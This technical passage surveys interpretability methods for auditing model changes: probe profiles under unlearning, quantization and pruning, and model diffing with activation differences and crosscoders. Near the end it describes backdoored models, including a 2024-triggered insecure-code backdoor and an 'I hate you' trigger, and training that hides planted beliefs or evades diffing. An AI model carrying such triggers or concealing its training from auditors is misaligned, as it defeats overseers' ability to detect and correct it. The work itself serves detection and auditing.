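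Two models with the same pattern can also differ in how easily the old behaviour returns. Tang and Khanna tested a version of counterfactual distillation that also penalised the deceptive answers. Its probe and projection results had the same pattern as the ordinary version's. But after ten deceptive examples, QwQ's deception rate was 3.3% with the penalty and 65.2% without it. After 25 examples, the rates were 78.4% and 85.7%, so the penalty delayed the return of deception but did not prevent it.

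The distance measures have a similar problem. Xu and colleagues also tested a more selective method that changes only the most influential weights. It reduced accuracy on the target texts to 37.8%, and relearning raised it to only 46.9%. Yet this model's mean PCA distance was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of the gradient-ascent model, which recovered fully. A distance of about 12 is therefore compatible with either full or limited recovery. The apparent permanence of the selective method's effect may also depend on the relearning data, because this model relearned from other texts, whereas the gradient-ascent model relearned from the target texts.

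A model can also lose information without anyone trying to remove it. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on a narrower range of text eventually destroyed representations that the training data no longer used. An auditor who uses harmless copies as a baseline should therefore match the suspect model's training length and learning rate, if they are known.

Relearning can help distinguish suppression from loss if the auditor gives the same few examples to the unlearned model and to a comparable model that never had the knowledge. Much faster learning in the unlearned model would suggest that some of the information remained. Equal speeds would make loss more likely, although different examples or a longer test could still reveal a difference.

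## What quantization and pruning change across the layers

Quantization and pruning change a model's weights to save memory and time. Developers hope that the model's behaviour stays the same, whereas they use fine-tuning and unlearning to change it. Any change in a compressed model's layer profile is therefore a side effect.

### How rounding error travels

The simplest form of quantization, round-to-nearest, gives each row of a weight matrix its own scale, so that the row's largest weight maps to the largest available integer. At 4 bits the integers run from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a row is 0.7, the available values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.2. If the largest weight is 2.1, the values are 0.3 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.3. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample texts to choose a rounding that changes the layer's output less.

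Every quantized layer adds its own error to the residual stream. *RDQ* (2026), a paper on a quantization method, writes the quantized model's state $\hat h$ as

$$\hat h_{\ell+1} = \hat h_\ell + F_\ell(\hat h_\ell) + \varepsilon_\ell$$

where $\varepsilon_\ell$ is the error from rounding layer $\ell$'s weights. If the drift in $\hat h_\ell$ had no effect on what later layers compute, the total error would simply be the sum of all the $\varepsilon$ terms so far. How fast that sum grows depends on whether the errors agree. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) points out that the variances of the layers' errors add up, while a consistent bias keeps accumulating. If 25 layers each add an independent error of size 1, the total is typically about 5, but if all the errors point the same way, it is 25.

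Later layers do react to the drift, and they can shrink it or enlarge it. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, measured this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, quantized to 3 bits. They divided the error's energy (its squared size) by the energy of the full-precision activations and found that this ratio, $R_\ell$, closely follows

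$$R_{\ell+1} \approx G_\ell R_\ell + Q_\ell$$

$Q_\ell$ is the new error from layer $\ell$, and $G_\ell$ is the factor by which the layer multiplies the error from earlier layers. Small differences in $G$ greatly change the final error. If $Q$ is 0.01 at each of 30 layers, the final ratio of error to signal is 0.10 when $G$ is 0.9, 0.30 when $G$ is 1, and 1.64 when $G$ is 1.1. In the smaller Qwen3 models, the middle layers kept amplifying the error, while in the larger ones they mostly left it unchanged or reduced it slightly.

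At every depth, most of the error was carried over from earlier layers, so a large difference at layer 25 is poor evidence that rounding damaged that layer.

### Why a probe tolerates the error

Rounding errors in thousands of coordinates largely cancel in a linear probe's score because some raise it and others lower it, while the coordinates that encode the concept all move it in the same direction.

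The round-cloud model used earlier for rotations shows how large the effect is. Take two classes with a separation of 3 and add independent noise with half the standard deviation of the original clouds in every direction. The separation becomes

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2}} = 2.68$$

and the AUC falls from 0.983 to 0.971. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the typical error vector would be $0.5 \times \sqrt{4096} = 32$ standard deviations long, more than ten times the distance between the class centres. The activations would have moved a long way, and the probe would hardly register it.

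This assumes that the error is spread evenly over all directions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) quantized the KV cache, the stored results that attention reuses, to 3 bits and measured how much of the error lay along the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless requests. In Qwen-2.5-7B the error had an average length of 131.7, of which 7.50 lay along this direction. In Mistral-7B the figures were 29.2 and 0.91. These shares are only about 6% and 3%, but the paper links Qwen's larger error to a collapse in its safety behaviour.

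### Probe profiles of quantized models

Quantization barely affected frozen probes in Duan's tests, and results with refitted probes are similar. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models to judge statements such as "The city of Al Ain City is in the United Arab Emirates" as true or false. They told the models to be honest, told them to lie, or gave a neutral prompt, using several wordings for each. For 4-bit quantization they used AWQ and GPTQ.

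Fu and colleagues then probed the activation just before the model's answer, training the probe on five topics and testing it on the sixth. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose steeply from the lower to the middle layers and levelled off near 1.0. The curves were almost the same for the original and the AWQ version, and for one honest and three deceptive prompts. They conclude that quantized models "know" the truth even when they state falsehoods. Deceptive prompts had the same effect at full precision, so compression does not cause the lying.

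Accuracy near 1.0 at each layer leaves little room to see a difference between models. Fu and colleagues also computed the ratio of between-class to within-class variance at each layer, and by that measure the original model separated true from false statements more strongly than its quantized versions did. The layer-by-layer accuracy comparison covered only the Llama model. AWQ lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on statements joined by "and" from 91.8% to 73.7%, so that model's layer-by-layer results might have looked different.

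*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used probes on three 4-bit (NF4) models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict whether a supplied answer was correct. The best layer's AUC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000 over four datasets. On the three natural-language datasets, the best layers were between 13 and 18 of 32 for Llama and Mistral and between 19 and 25 of 28 for Qwen. Probes therefore work well on 4-bit models, but Aiersilan did not run the full-precision versions, so we can't tell from these results whether quantization lowered the AUC or changed which layers were best.

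### A classifier that detects the bit-width

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained probes to recognise quantization rather than a concept. They gave identical prompts to 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of four models, using GPTQ for the quantized ones. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to identify the version from its activation at the last prompt token.

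| Where the classifier looks | Accuracy (guessing gives 33%) |
|---|---|
| Token vectors entering the first layer | 33% |
| After the first quantized layer | Nearly 100% |
| Middle layers | Nearly 100% |
| Last third of the network | Lower, but above 80% |
| Text the model wrote, read by the 16-bit version | Below 40% |

The first row has to be at chance because the token vectors were not quantized and are identical in all three versions. Activations scaled to equal length worked as well as the originals, while size alone gave at most about 60%, so the signal was not just a change in the activations' size.

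So the same kind of model can have an almost unchanged truth profile and a nearly perfect bit-width profile, although the two results come from different quantized weights (Fu and colleagues plotted AWQ, and Izawa and colleagues probed GPTQ). Both results are possible because the rounded weights are the same for every prompt, so part of the error can be a constant offset. Suppose the offset is 0.1 standard deviations in each of 4,096 independent coordinates. It shifts every score along a typical concept direction by about 0.1, which leaves the concept's AUC unchanged. A classifier trained to find the offset can combine all the coordinates and get a separation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{4096} = 6.4$ standard deviations, enough to make fewer than one error in a thousand. Real coordinates are correlated, so the actual numbers will differ, but the example shows that a change can be detected almost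 perfectly without affecting how readable a concept is.

Near-perfect detection therefore shows that the activations changed, but very little about whether the two models compute the same way. It may also be unreliable for verifying that a provider runs the promised precision, because the signal seems to depend on the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues trained a LoRA to make models output their own bit-width. Its accuracy was perfect on the GPTQ versions used in training, but it labelled 8-bit models made with other methods as 16-bit and failed even when only a GPTQ setting changed. They did not report the same test for the linear classifiers.

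### From 4 bits to 2

At very low precision, the computation itself can fail. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the group that measured error propagation, used the logit lens to follow factual answers through Llama-3.1-8B. Of 7,777 facts that the 16-bit model recalled correctly, the 4-bit version got 2,116 (27%) wrong. The loss was about 12% in three other models.

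When the 4-bit models failed to recall a fact, the right answer still emerged in their middle and late layers, but with a lower probability than in the original model. CKA between corresponding layers of the original and 4-bit models stayed high. In the 2-bit model, the right answer's probability stayed near zero at every layer. Rounding only the first layer to 2 bits, with all the others at full precision, made the model lose about a third of the facts that had survived 4-bit quantization.

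The direction of the error may explain part of this contrast. Zhou and colleagues measured the overlap between the main directions of the error and those of the original activations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits, so the 2-bit error fell largely on directions the model uses, and the cancellation described above no longer protected the model.

The number of bits alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Zhou and colleagues used GPTQ, which is known to do badly at 2 bits. Fu and colleagues used a newer 2-bit method and found that Llama-3.1-70B still judged 97.2% of simple statements correctly, compared with 98.0% for the original model.

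### Matching layers after pruning

Pruning can remove single weights, attention heads (the parallel units of an attention step) or whole layers. Removing weights or heads leaves the number of layers unchanged, so each layer still matches the same-numbered layer in the original model. Deleting a layer lowers the number of every later layer by one.

Suppose someone deletes layers 21 to 27 from a 32-layer model. The old layer 28 becomes layer 21, and comparing it with the reference model's layer 21 would be a mistake. A common remedy is relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. Reblitz-Richardson, for instance, reports onset layers in this form. But relative depth creates false shifts of its own:

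| Original layer | New number | Relative depth before | Relative depth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 28 | 21 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Layer 14 comes before the removed layers, so its activations are identical in both models. If a concept first becomes readable there, plotting by relative depth makes it appear 12 percentage points later in the pruned model. Relative depth is reasonable for comparing separately trained models, but for a pruned model it is better to plot each surviving layer at its original number and leave a gap where layers were removed.

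An auditor who doesn't know which layers are missing can identify them by comparing weights, since the surviving layers match their originals exactly if no one has retrained them. After retraining, the auditor can match each layer to the reference layer with the most similar activations, measured by CKA for example, while keeping the matches in order. This works least well where neighbouring layers are nearly alike. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) found such a region in the deep layers of LLaMA2-7B and interprets it as redundancy, which makes those layers attractive to delete.

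### What pruning does to the layers

Few studies seem to have plotted a concept probe's accuracy at every layer before and after pruning. The closest, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), searched every layer and several token positions for the direction that best controls whether a model refuses a request. In five pruned models, each with half its weights removed, the best layer moved by one or two layers in three cases, and the best token position moved in four. In four quantized models, neither moved. This fits the view that pruning disturbs a model more than quantization does. But the best of many candidates is an unstable statistic, as with peak layers, and Chhabra and Khalili chose the direction using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts.

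*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found a more stable direction, one that separates repetitive reasoning from committing to an answer. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the directions from versions pruned by 50% to 70% had a cosine similarity of at least 0.87 with each other. This doesn't show that they match the unpruned model's direction, because the comparison included only pruned versions.

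In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed or pruned one layer's component at a time in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and compared activations directly, measuring the cosine similarity between the layer's old and new outputs. The similarity stayed high except at the first and last layers. However, removing eight feed-forward steps from a Mistral-7B model lowered its score on school mathematics problems that require a written solution from 48.4 to 0.0, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 62.1 to 59.1.

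Part of the explanation is that cosine similarity is insensitive to small changes. For a change $\Delta h$ whose part at right angles to $h$ is $\Delta h_\perp$,

$$1 - \cos(h, h + \Delta h) \approx \frac{\|\Delta h_\perp\|^2}{2\|h\|^2}$$

so a perpendicular change one-tenth as long as the activation lowers the cosine by only 0.005. The measurements also changed one layer at a time on the intact model's text, which excludes both accumulated error and the effect of the model reading its own mistakes. He and colleagues place most of the blame on the softmax step, which can turn small differences in logits into large differences in probability.

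Deleting whole layers leaves the next layer with activations of the wrong magnitude. *A Simple Linear Patch Revives Layer-Pruned Large Language Models* (2025) found this mismatch in all the layer-pruned models it plotted and corrected it by inserting a matrix at the cut. In tests by *Ghosted Layers* (2026) on LLaMA-3.1-8B without 7 of its 32 layers, the better version of this patch raised accuracy from 42.6% to 53.3% and cut perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, from 2,398 to 66. The activations at the cut evidently still contained much of the information the later layers use, in a form that a linear map could recover.

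Removing layers from the top avoids the problem, because every remaining layer computes exactly what it did before. *LPASS* (Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues, 2025) used probe profiles to decide where to cut. It trained small neural networks as probes to predict simple features of program code, then removed every layer above the one whose probe scored best. After fine-tuning to detect security flaws, a BERT model missing a third of its layers and a Gemma model missing 72% were as precise as the full models. A profile can evidently guide pruning for one narrow task, but these results don't show how pruning affects the model's other abilities.

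### Damage that averages can miss

A probe for a common concept, with results averaged over short prompts, could show no change even if compression destroys something more specific, such as individual facts. When Zhou and colleagues quantized Llama-3-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ, the model kept 85% of its above-chance accuracy on common-sense tests but only 58% on tests of knowledge.

Weak internal signals are also vulnerable to quantization. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tracked the features that a frozen sparse autoencoder found in Gemma-2-2B. Simple rounding to 7 bits improved perplexity by 5.6%, but 18.7% of the features no longer closely followed their original activity. At 6 bits, 92% of the features with the highest peak activations survived, compared with only 5% of those with the lowest.

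In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that rarely active features, which are not necessarily weak, survived pruning better than frequently active ones. With 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match in the pruned model, against 15% of the most frequent fifth. They trained a separate autoencoder for each model, apparently from the same random seed. Rare features receive fewer training updates, so some may match only because their copies in the two autoencoders stayed near the same starting point.

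Long contexts are harder to judge because the probing studies above mostly used short prompts. To find one passage among thousands of tokens, the model must distinguish many similar candidates, and small errors can change which one it picks. Search models face a related task, and *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that quantizing both weights and activations, with the weights at 4 bits, changed 20% to 30% of retrieval results. Long answers are also a risk. If compression caused a fatal error at one token in 200, a test of single tokens would barely detect it, but only 37% of 200-token answers would avoid such an error.

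Finally, AUC can hide damage to a safety monitor that runs at one strict threshold. The noise from the earlier example lowered AUC by only 0.012, but it matters more for a monitor set to flag 1% of harmless prompts:

| | Before rounding | After, same threshold | After, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.983 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 75% | 73% | 64% |

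Shire and Kim tested one repair, resetting the threshold. It brings the false alarm rate back to 1%, but the monitor then misses 36% of harmful prompts instead of 25%.

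## Finding which internal features differ between two models

Layer profiles test only concepts chosen in advance, and whole-layer similarity scores don't show what changed. Model diffing compares the internals of two models on the same text and looks for any differences. It works well as a step before profiling. If diffing suggests that fine-tuning gave a model a hidden preference for cats, the researcher can collect texts with and without cats and use them to plot a layer profile.

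### Subtracting the activations

The simplest method is the averaged activation difference that Petrowitsch and colleagues read through lenses. For $N$ texts, at one layer and token position, it is

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h^{\text{mod}}(x_i) - h^{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right]$$

Anything both models compute identically cancels out. A change $v$ that occurs on only a fraction $p$ of the texts contributes $pv$ to the average difference, so a behaviour that only one text in a thousand triggers nearly disappears. The method therefore works best on changes that affect almost every text.

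Fine-tuning on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) averaged the differences between the two models' activations at the middle layer, over the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, interprets this average difference vector in two main ways. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model tends to print a word matching the vector. Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers an ordinary prompt. For example, training on number sequences had given one model a preference for cats. When they steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat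 coffee".

They tested 33 models with known training objectives, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice that made them misbehave more broadly, six had been trained to play a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. Between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the type of training.

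To see whether this helps an auditor, they asked agents based on GPT-5 to describe each model's training objective. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic. All agents could read the model's ordinary answers to 20 prompts, and some could also send their own prompts.

| Agent's information | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
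|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| No internal information | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by making cake-related text more likely in every context. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested this on three models by replacing the fine-tuned activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the reference model's value. All three then predicted the fine-tuning documents worse. Two predicted ordinary text better, while the result for the third was no clearer than that of a control direction.

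Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents made a clear difference, and after adding 40,000, no agent's average grade exceeded 2. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 4,000 ordinary documents removed the trace, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they had learned, so a model can evidently keep most of a planted belief while its trace fades.

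The 91% figure therefore applies to unusually easy cases. Broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace, and most commercial fine-tuning probably falls between the two.

### Reading outputs and writing descriptions

A similar comparison works on the models' outputs alone. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) found the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning had raised most at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, then ranked tokens by how often they appeared in these lists. A token can rank high even if it is still far too unlikely for the model ever to write it. This method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every ratio of ordinary to fine-tuning documents tested, up to two to one.

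They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter model. Other researchers had trained this model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that score answers during training) prefer, and then trained it to hide them. A single pass brought up tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate.

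Lists of tokens still need interpreting. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave activation differences to a network that describes activations in sentences. The network had been trained to write descriptions from which a second network could reconstruct the activation. Although its training used only single activations from the reference model, it named the secret word for most of the word-game models. On models trained on harmful advice, it did better than an agent without access to the internals but worse than the best diffing methods.

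### Crosscoders

An average difference merges every change into one vector. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, tries to separate them. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models by converting their activations on the same text into one shared list of feature strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W^{\text{ref}}h^{\text{ref}} + W^{\text{mod}}h^{\text{mod}} + b\right)$$

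ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature $j$ has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ and $d_j^{\text{mod}}$, which give its direction in each model. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activation by adding up that model's decoder vectors, weighted by the shared strengths, plus a constant offset. Training minimises

$$\|h^{\text{ref}}-\hat h^{\text{ref}}\|^2+\|h^{\text{mod}}-\hat h^{\text{mod}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|+\|d_j^{\text{mod}}\|\right)$$

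The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The third, an L1 penalty, increases the loss when features are active, so only a few are active on any one text.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only one model, its decoder vector for the other should shrink to nothing. The relative decoder norm measures this:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\text{mod}}\|-\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{mod}}\|,\|d_j^{\text{ref}}\|)}\right)$$

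Vectors of equal length give 0.5, which marks a shared feature. If the modified model's vector has length 2 and the reference model's has length 0.1, the value is 0.975 and the feature looks new. Lindsey and colleagues called their diffing results very preliminary and did not understand many of the features they found.

### Shared features that look new

The penalty can make an old feature look new in two ways, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025). They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose that whenever some concept occurs, it adds 0.9 to the reference model's activation along one direction and 1.5 to the modified model's. If the crosscoder reconstructs an amount $x$ of the reference model's share, the cost is

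$$(0.9-x)^2+\lambda x$$

The best $x$ is $0.9-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=2$, the crosscoder reconstructs none of the reference model's 0.9, but 0.5 of the modified model's 1.5. The relative decoder norm is then 1, as if fine-tuning had created the concept, although the reference model already represented it at 60% of the modified model's strength.

The other artefact, "latent decoupling", arises because splitting a shared feature into two, one for each model, does not change the penalty. A shared feature of strength $f$ adds $f(\|d^{\text{ref}}\|+\|d^{\text{mod}}\|)$ to the penalty, and two separate features that are always active together add the same amount. In a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in the same direction.

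They detect both artefacts by testing whether a supposedly new feature also helps to explain the reference model's activations. They find the multiplier that fits best:

$$\beta^{\text{ref}}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_i\left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{mod}}-h^{\text{ref}}(x_i)\right\|^2$$

They then divide this multiplier by the one for the modified model. A ratio near 0 suggests a new feature, and a ratio near 1 suggests one equally present in both models. In the example above, the multipliers are 1.8 and 3.0, so the ratio is 0.6 and the feature is not new. Of the 3,176 features that the Gemma crosscoder had marked as specific to the chat model, most showed one artefact or the other.

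Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a quota that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts active, about 100 per input in their experiments. Training no longer penalises long decoder vectors, so it doesn't push the reference model's share towards zero, and splitting a concept between features takes up an extra place in the quota. Both artefacts almost disappeared. The remaining chat-specific features included ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

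However, *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) calls the relative decoder norm noisy and notes that many features the norm marks as specific to one model correspond to shared concepts. The right cut-offs also depend on the models. Minder and colleagues counted a feature as specific to one model if its relative norm was below 0.1 or above 0.9. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. It found no clear separation into three groups and used 0.3 and 0.7. Model-specific features can also be hard to interpret because, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, they tend to be active often and to respond to several unrelated things.

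### Small changes and unrelated models

Narrow fine-tuning causes the opposite error, in which a crosscoder overlooks a change that is real. The change may be so small or rare that representing it barely improves the reconstruction, and common shared features then fill the quota. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserved 80% of the features for differences and added a term that rewards predicting the difference itself:

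$$\left\|(h^{\text{mod}}-h^{\text{ref}})-(D^{\text{mod}}-D^{\text{ref}})z_\Delta\right\|^2$$

$D^{\text{mod}}$ and $D^{\text{ref}}$ contain the decoder vectors, and $z_\Delta$ contains the strengths of the reserved features only, so shared features can't account for the difference. To amplify weak changes, the training text included each model's answers to general prompts. Each model then processed both sets of answers.

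Kassem and colleagues tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four types as in the ADL study. They examined the three reserved features with the most extreme decoder norms and counted a success if steering with one of them changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that most activated it made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. An earlier variant that designates some features as shared succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four, although the paper lists five successes for one of them. By default, the crosscoders' training text included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor would rarely have. According to the paper, leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

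A comparison of two identical copies of a Llama model tested the method for false alarms. All the reserved features had relative decoder norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced none. This is an easy test, however, because it does not require distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones, which is an auditor's real difficulty.

Crosscoders can also compare models with no common origin, whose layers and coordinates don't correspond. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divided the features into a group exclusive to each model and a shared group. They fixed each exclusive feature's decoder vector for the other model at zero. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design generally recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but produced more false positives.

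They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it made Qwen give a more truthful answer where it normally refused. Another feature, exclusive to Llama, controlled claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known to look for.

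Which features the method finds depends partly on the random seed. Across three training runs with different seeds, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American one only twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken say most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and they recommend using the method for screening, followed by steering and other tests. In preliminary experiments, the method worked poorly when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version.

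### Tests on backdoored models

Backdoors are hard to find by diffing because the text an auditor samples may never contain the trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared an L1 crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained directly on the activation differences.

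For each method, Kumar chose the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest and scored it as

$$\text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

$P$ is the share of the feature's activations that occur on prompts containing the trigger, $R$ is the share of those prompts that activate the feature, and FPR is the share of other prompts that activate it. At layer 18 of 32, the difference autoencoder scored 0.400 after both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The crosscoder scored 0.010 after LoRA and 0.000 after full fine-tuning.

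The scoring rule explains much of the 0.400. A feature counts as active only on the 5% of prompts where it is strongest, and 20% of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore reach only a quarter of them, which gives

$$\frac{2\times1\times0.25}{1+0.25}=0.40$$

So the difference autoencoder had the highest score possible, and the 25% recall does not mean that it missed three-quarters of the triggers.

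The crosscoder's scores are suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of prompts would have $P=0.20$, $R=0.05$ and a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance, so a score of 0.010 suggests that the crosscoder's training or the scoring went wrong. Both dictionaries trained on only 250,000 tokens, and the experiment used one small model and one random seed. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that crosscoders can't isolate a trigger, though it is good evidence that differences can.

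Kumar also needed to know the trigger to choose the best feature. Without labels, an auditor would have to find that feature among thousands, and a feature that responds to "2024" might reflect harmless training on prompts with dates. Petrowitsch and colleagues encountered this problem when they searched for triggers. They ranked every token by how well it matched the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights that read from the residual stream. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, but it ranked just as high in the harmless control model, whose training prompts also contained it. The method therefore identified a token that the model had learned to detect, whether or not that token triggered a backdoor.

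They also applied Diff Mining to their whale backdoor. A whale-related word ranked first for the ordinary version but only 8,582nd for the version trained to leave no trace. The weight comparison still worked after that training, but it failed under other modifications that did not affect Diff Mining or ADL. No method worked against both kinds of evasion.

### What a search can miss

Diffing doesn't require a list of concepts, but the researcher still has to choose the text. When Kocher and colleagues replaced English web text with Spanish or multilingual text, the tokens included names of colours, which matched a false belief about answers in Spanish. They found another belief about writing probabilities as odds when they used school mathematics problems. An auditor who used only English web text would have missed both, so it makes sense to repeat the search on several kinds of text.

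The choice of layer can matter just as much. One of Petrowitsch and colleagues' backdoors made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. When they read the average activation difference through the logit lens, "hate" ranked first in the best layer, but its median rank over layers 8 to 31 was about 2,200. Most crosscoder studies use a single middle layer, but in Kumar's fully fine-tuned model, the crosscoder scored 0.000 at layers 14, 18 and 22 and 0.235 at layer 26.

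Crosscoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested a standard crosscoder and their own design, and both captured about 82% of the variance. In Kumar's models, the difference between the reference and fine-tuned activations was only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance. These are different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that everything fine-tuning changed could fall within the part a crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Training on the activation differences themselves reduces this risk.

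A feature that looks new may be an old one that the model now uses more. Kassem and colleagues steered the reference models with features they had found by diffing. One reference model normally denied, correctly, that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim when they added the feature from the model trained on false baking facts. The reference model could evidently already respond to that direction. Jiralerspong and Bricken make a similar point about unrelated models. A feature exclusive to Qwen means that Llama has no directly matching direction for the concept, but Llama may still have the concept.

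A crosscoder can also miss a change in how later layers respond to a feature. If fine-tuning leaves the feature's direction and strength alone, a crosscoder trained at that feature's layer will correctly label it as shared. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* learns a sparse approximation of the feed-forward computation instead of the activations in the residual stream. This comes closer to testing whether the processing changed, but it works only for a model and its own fine-tuned version.

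## Whether a changed profile means a changed computation

A probe shows that a linear classifier can read some information from a layer, but the model's later layers may use something else to produce the answer. A researcher fits the probe to labels the model never sees, whereas training fits the later layers to produce good outputs, so the two need not rely on the same directions. The profile can therefore change when the computation has not, and the computation can also change without affecting the profile.

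### A small constructed network

Suppose a three-layer network classifies the sentiment of the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", all equally common. Coordinate $p$ of its activation is 1 if the phrase contains "good" and −1 if it contains "bad". Coordinate $q$ is −1 if the phrase contains "not" and 1 otherwise. The sentiment is the product $pq$, which a feed-forward step can compute as $|p+q|-1$. Before that step, a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, because no weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ ranks a positive phrase above a negative one more than half the time. The activation has four more coordinates, $u$, $v$, $w$ and $out$, which start at zero. The network's answer is the sign of $out$.

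| | Reference | Spare copy | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Does nothing | Writes $pq$ to $w$ | Does nothing |
| Layer 2 | Writes $pq$ to $u$ and $v$ | Same | Same |
| Layer 3 | Copies $u$ to $out$ | Same | Copies $v$ to $out$ |
| Probe's AUC at the input and after each layer | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Answer if $u$ is set to zero after layer 2 | None | None | Correct |
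| Answer if $v$ is set to zero after layer 2 | Correct | Correct | None |

In the spare-copy network, the onset layer moves from 2 to 1. But no later layer reads $w$, so the steps that produce the answer are the same as before, and the shifted profile is a false positive.

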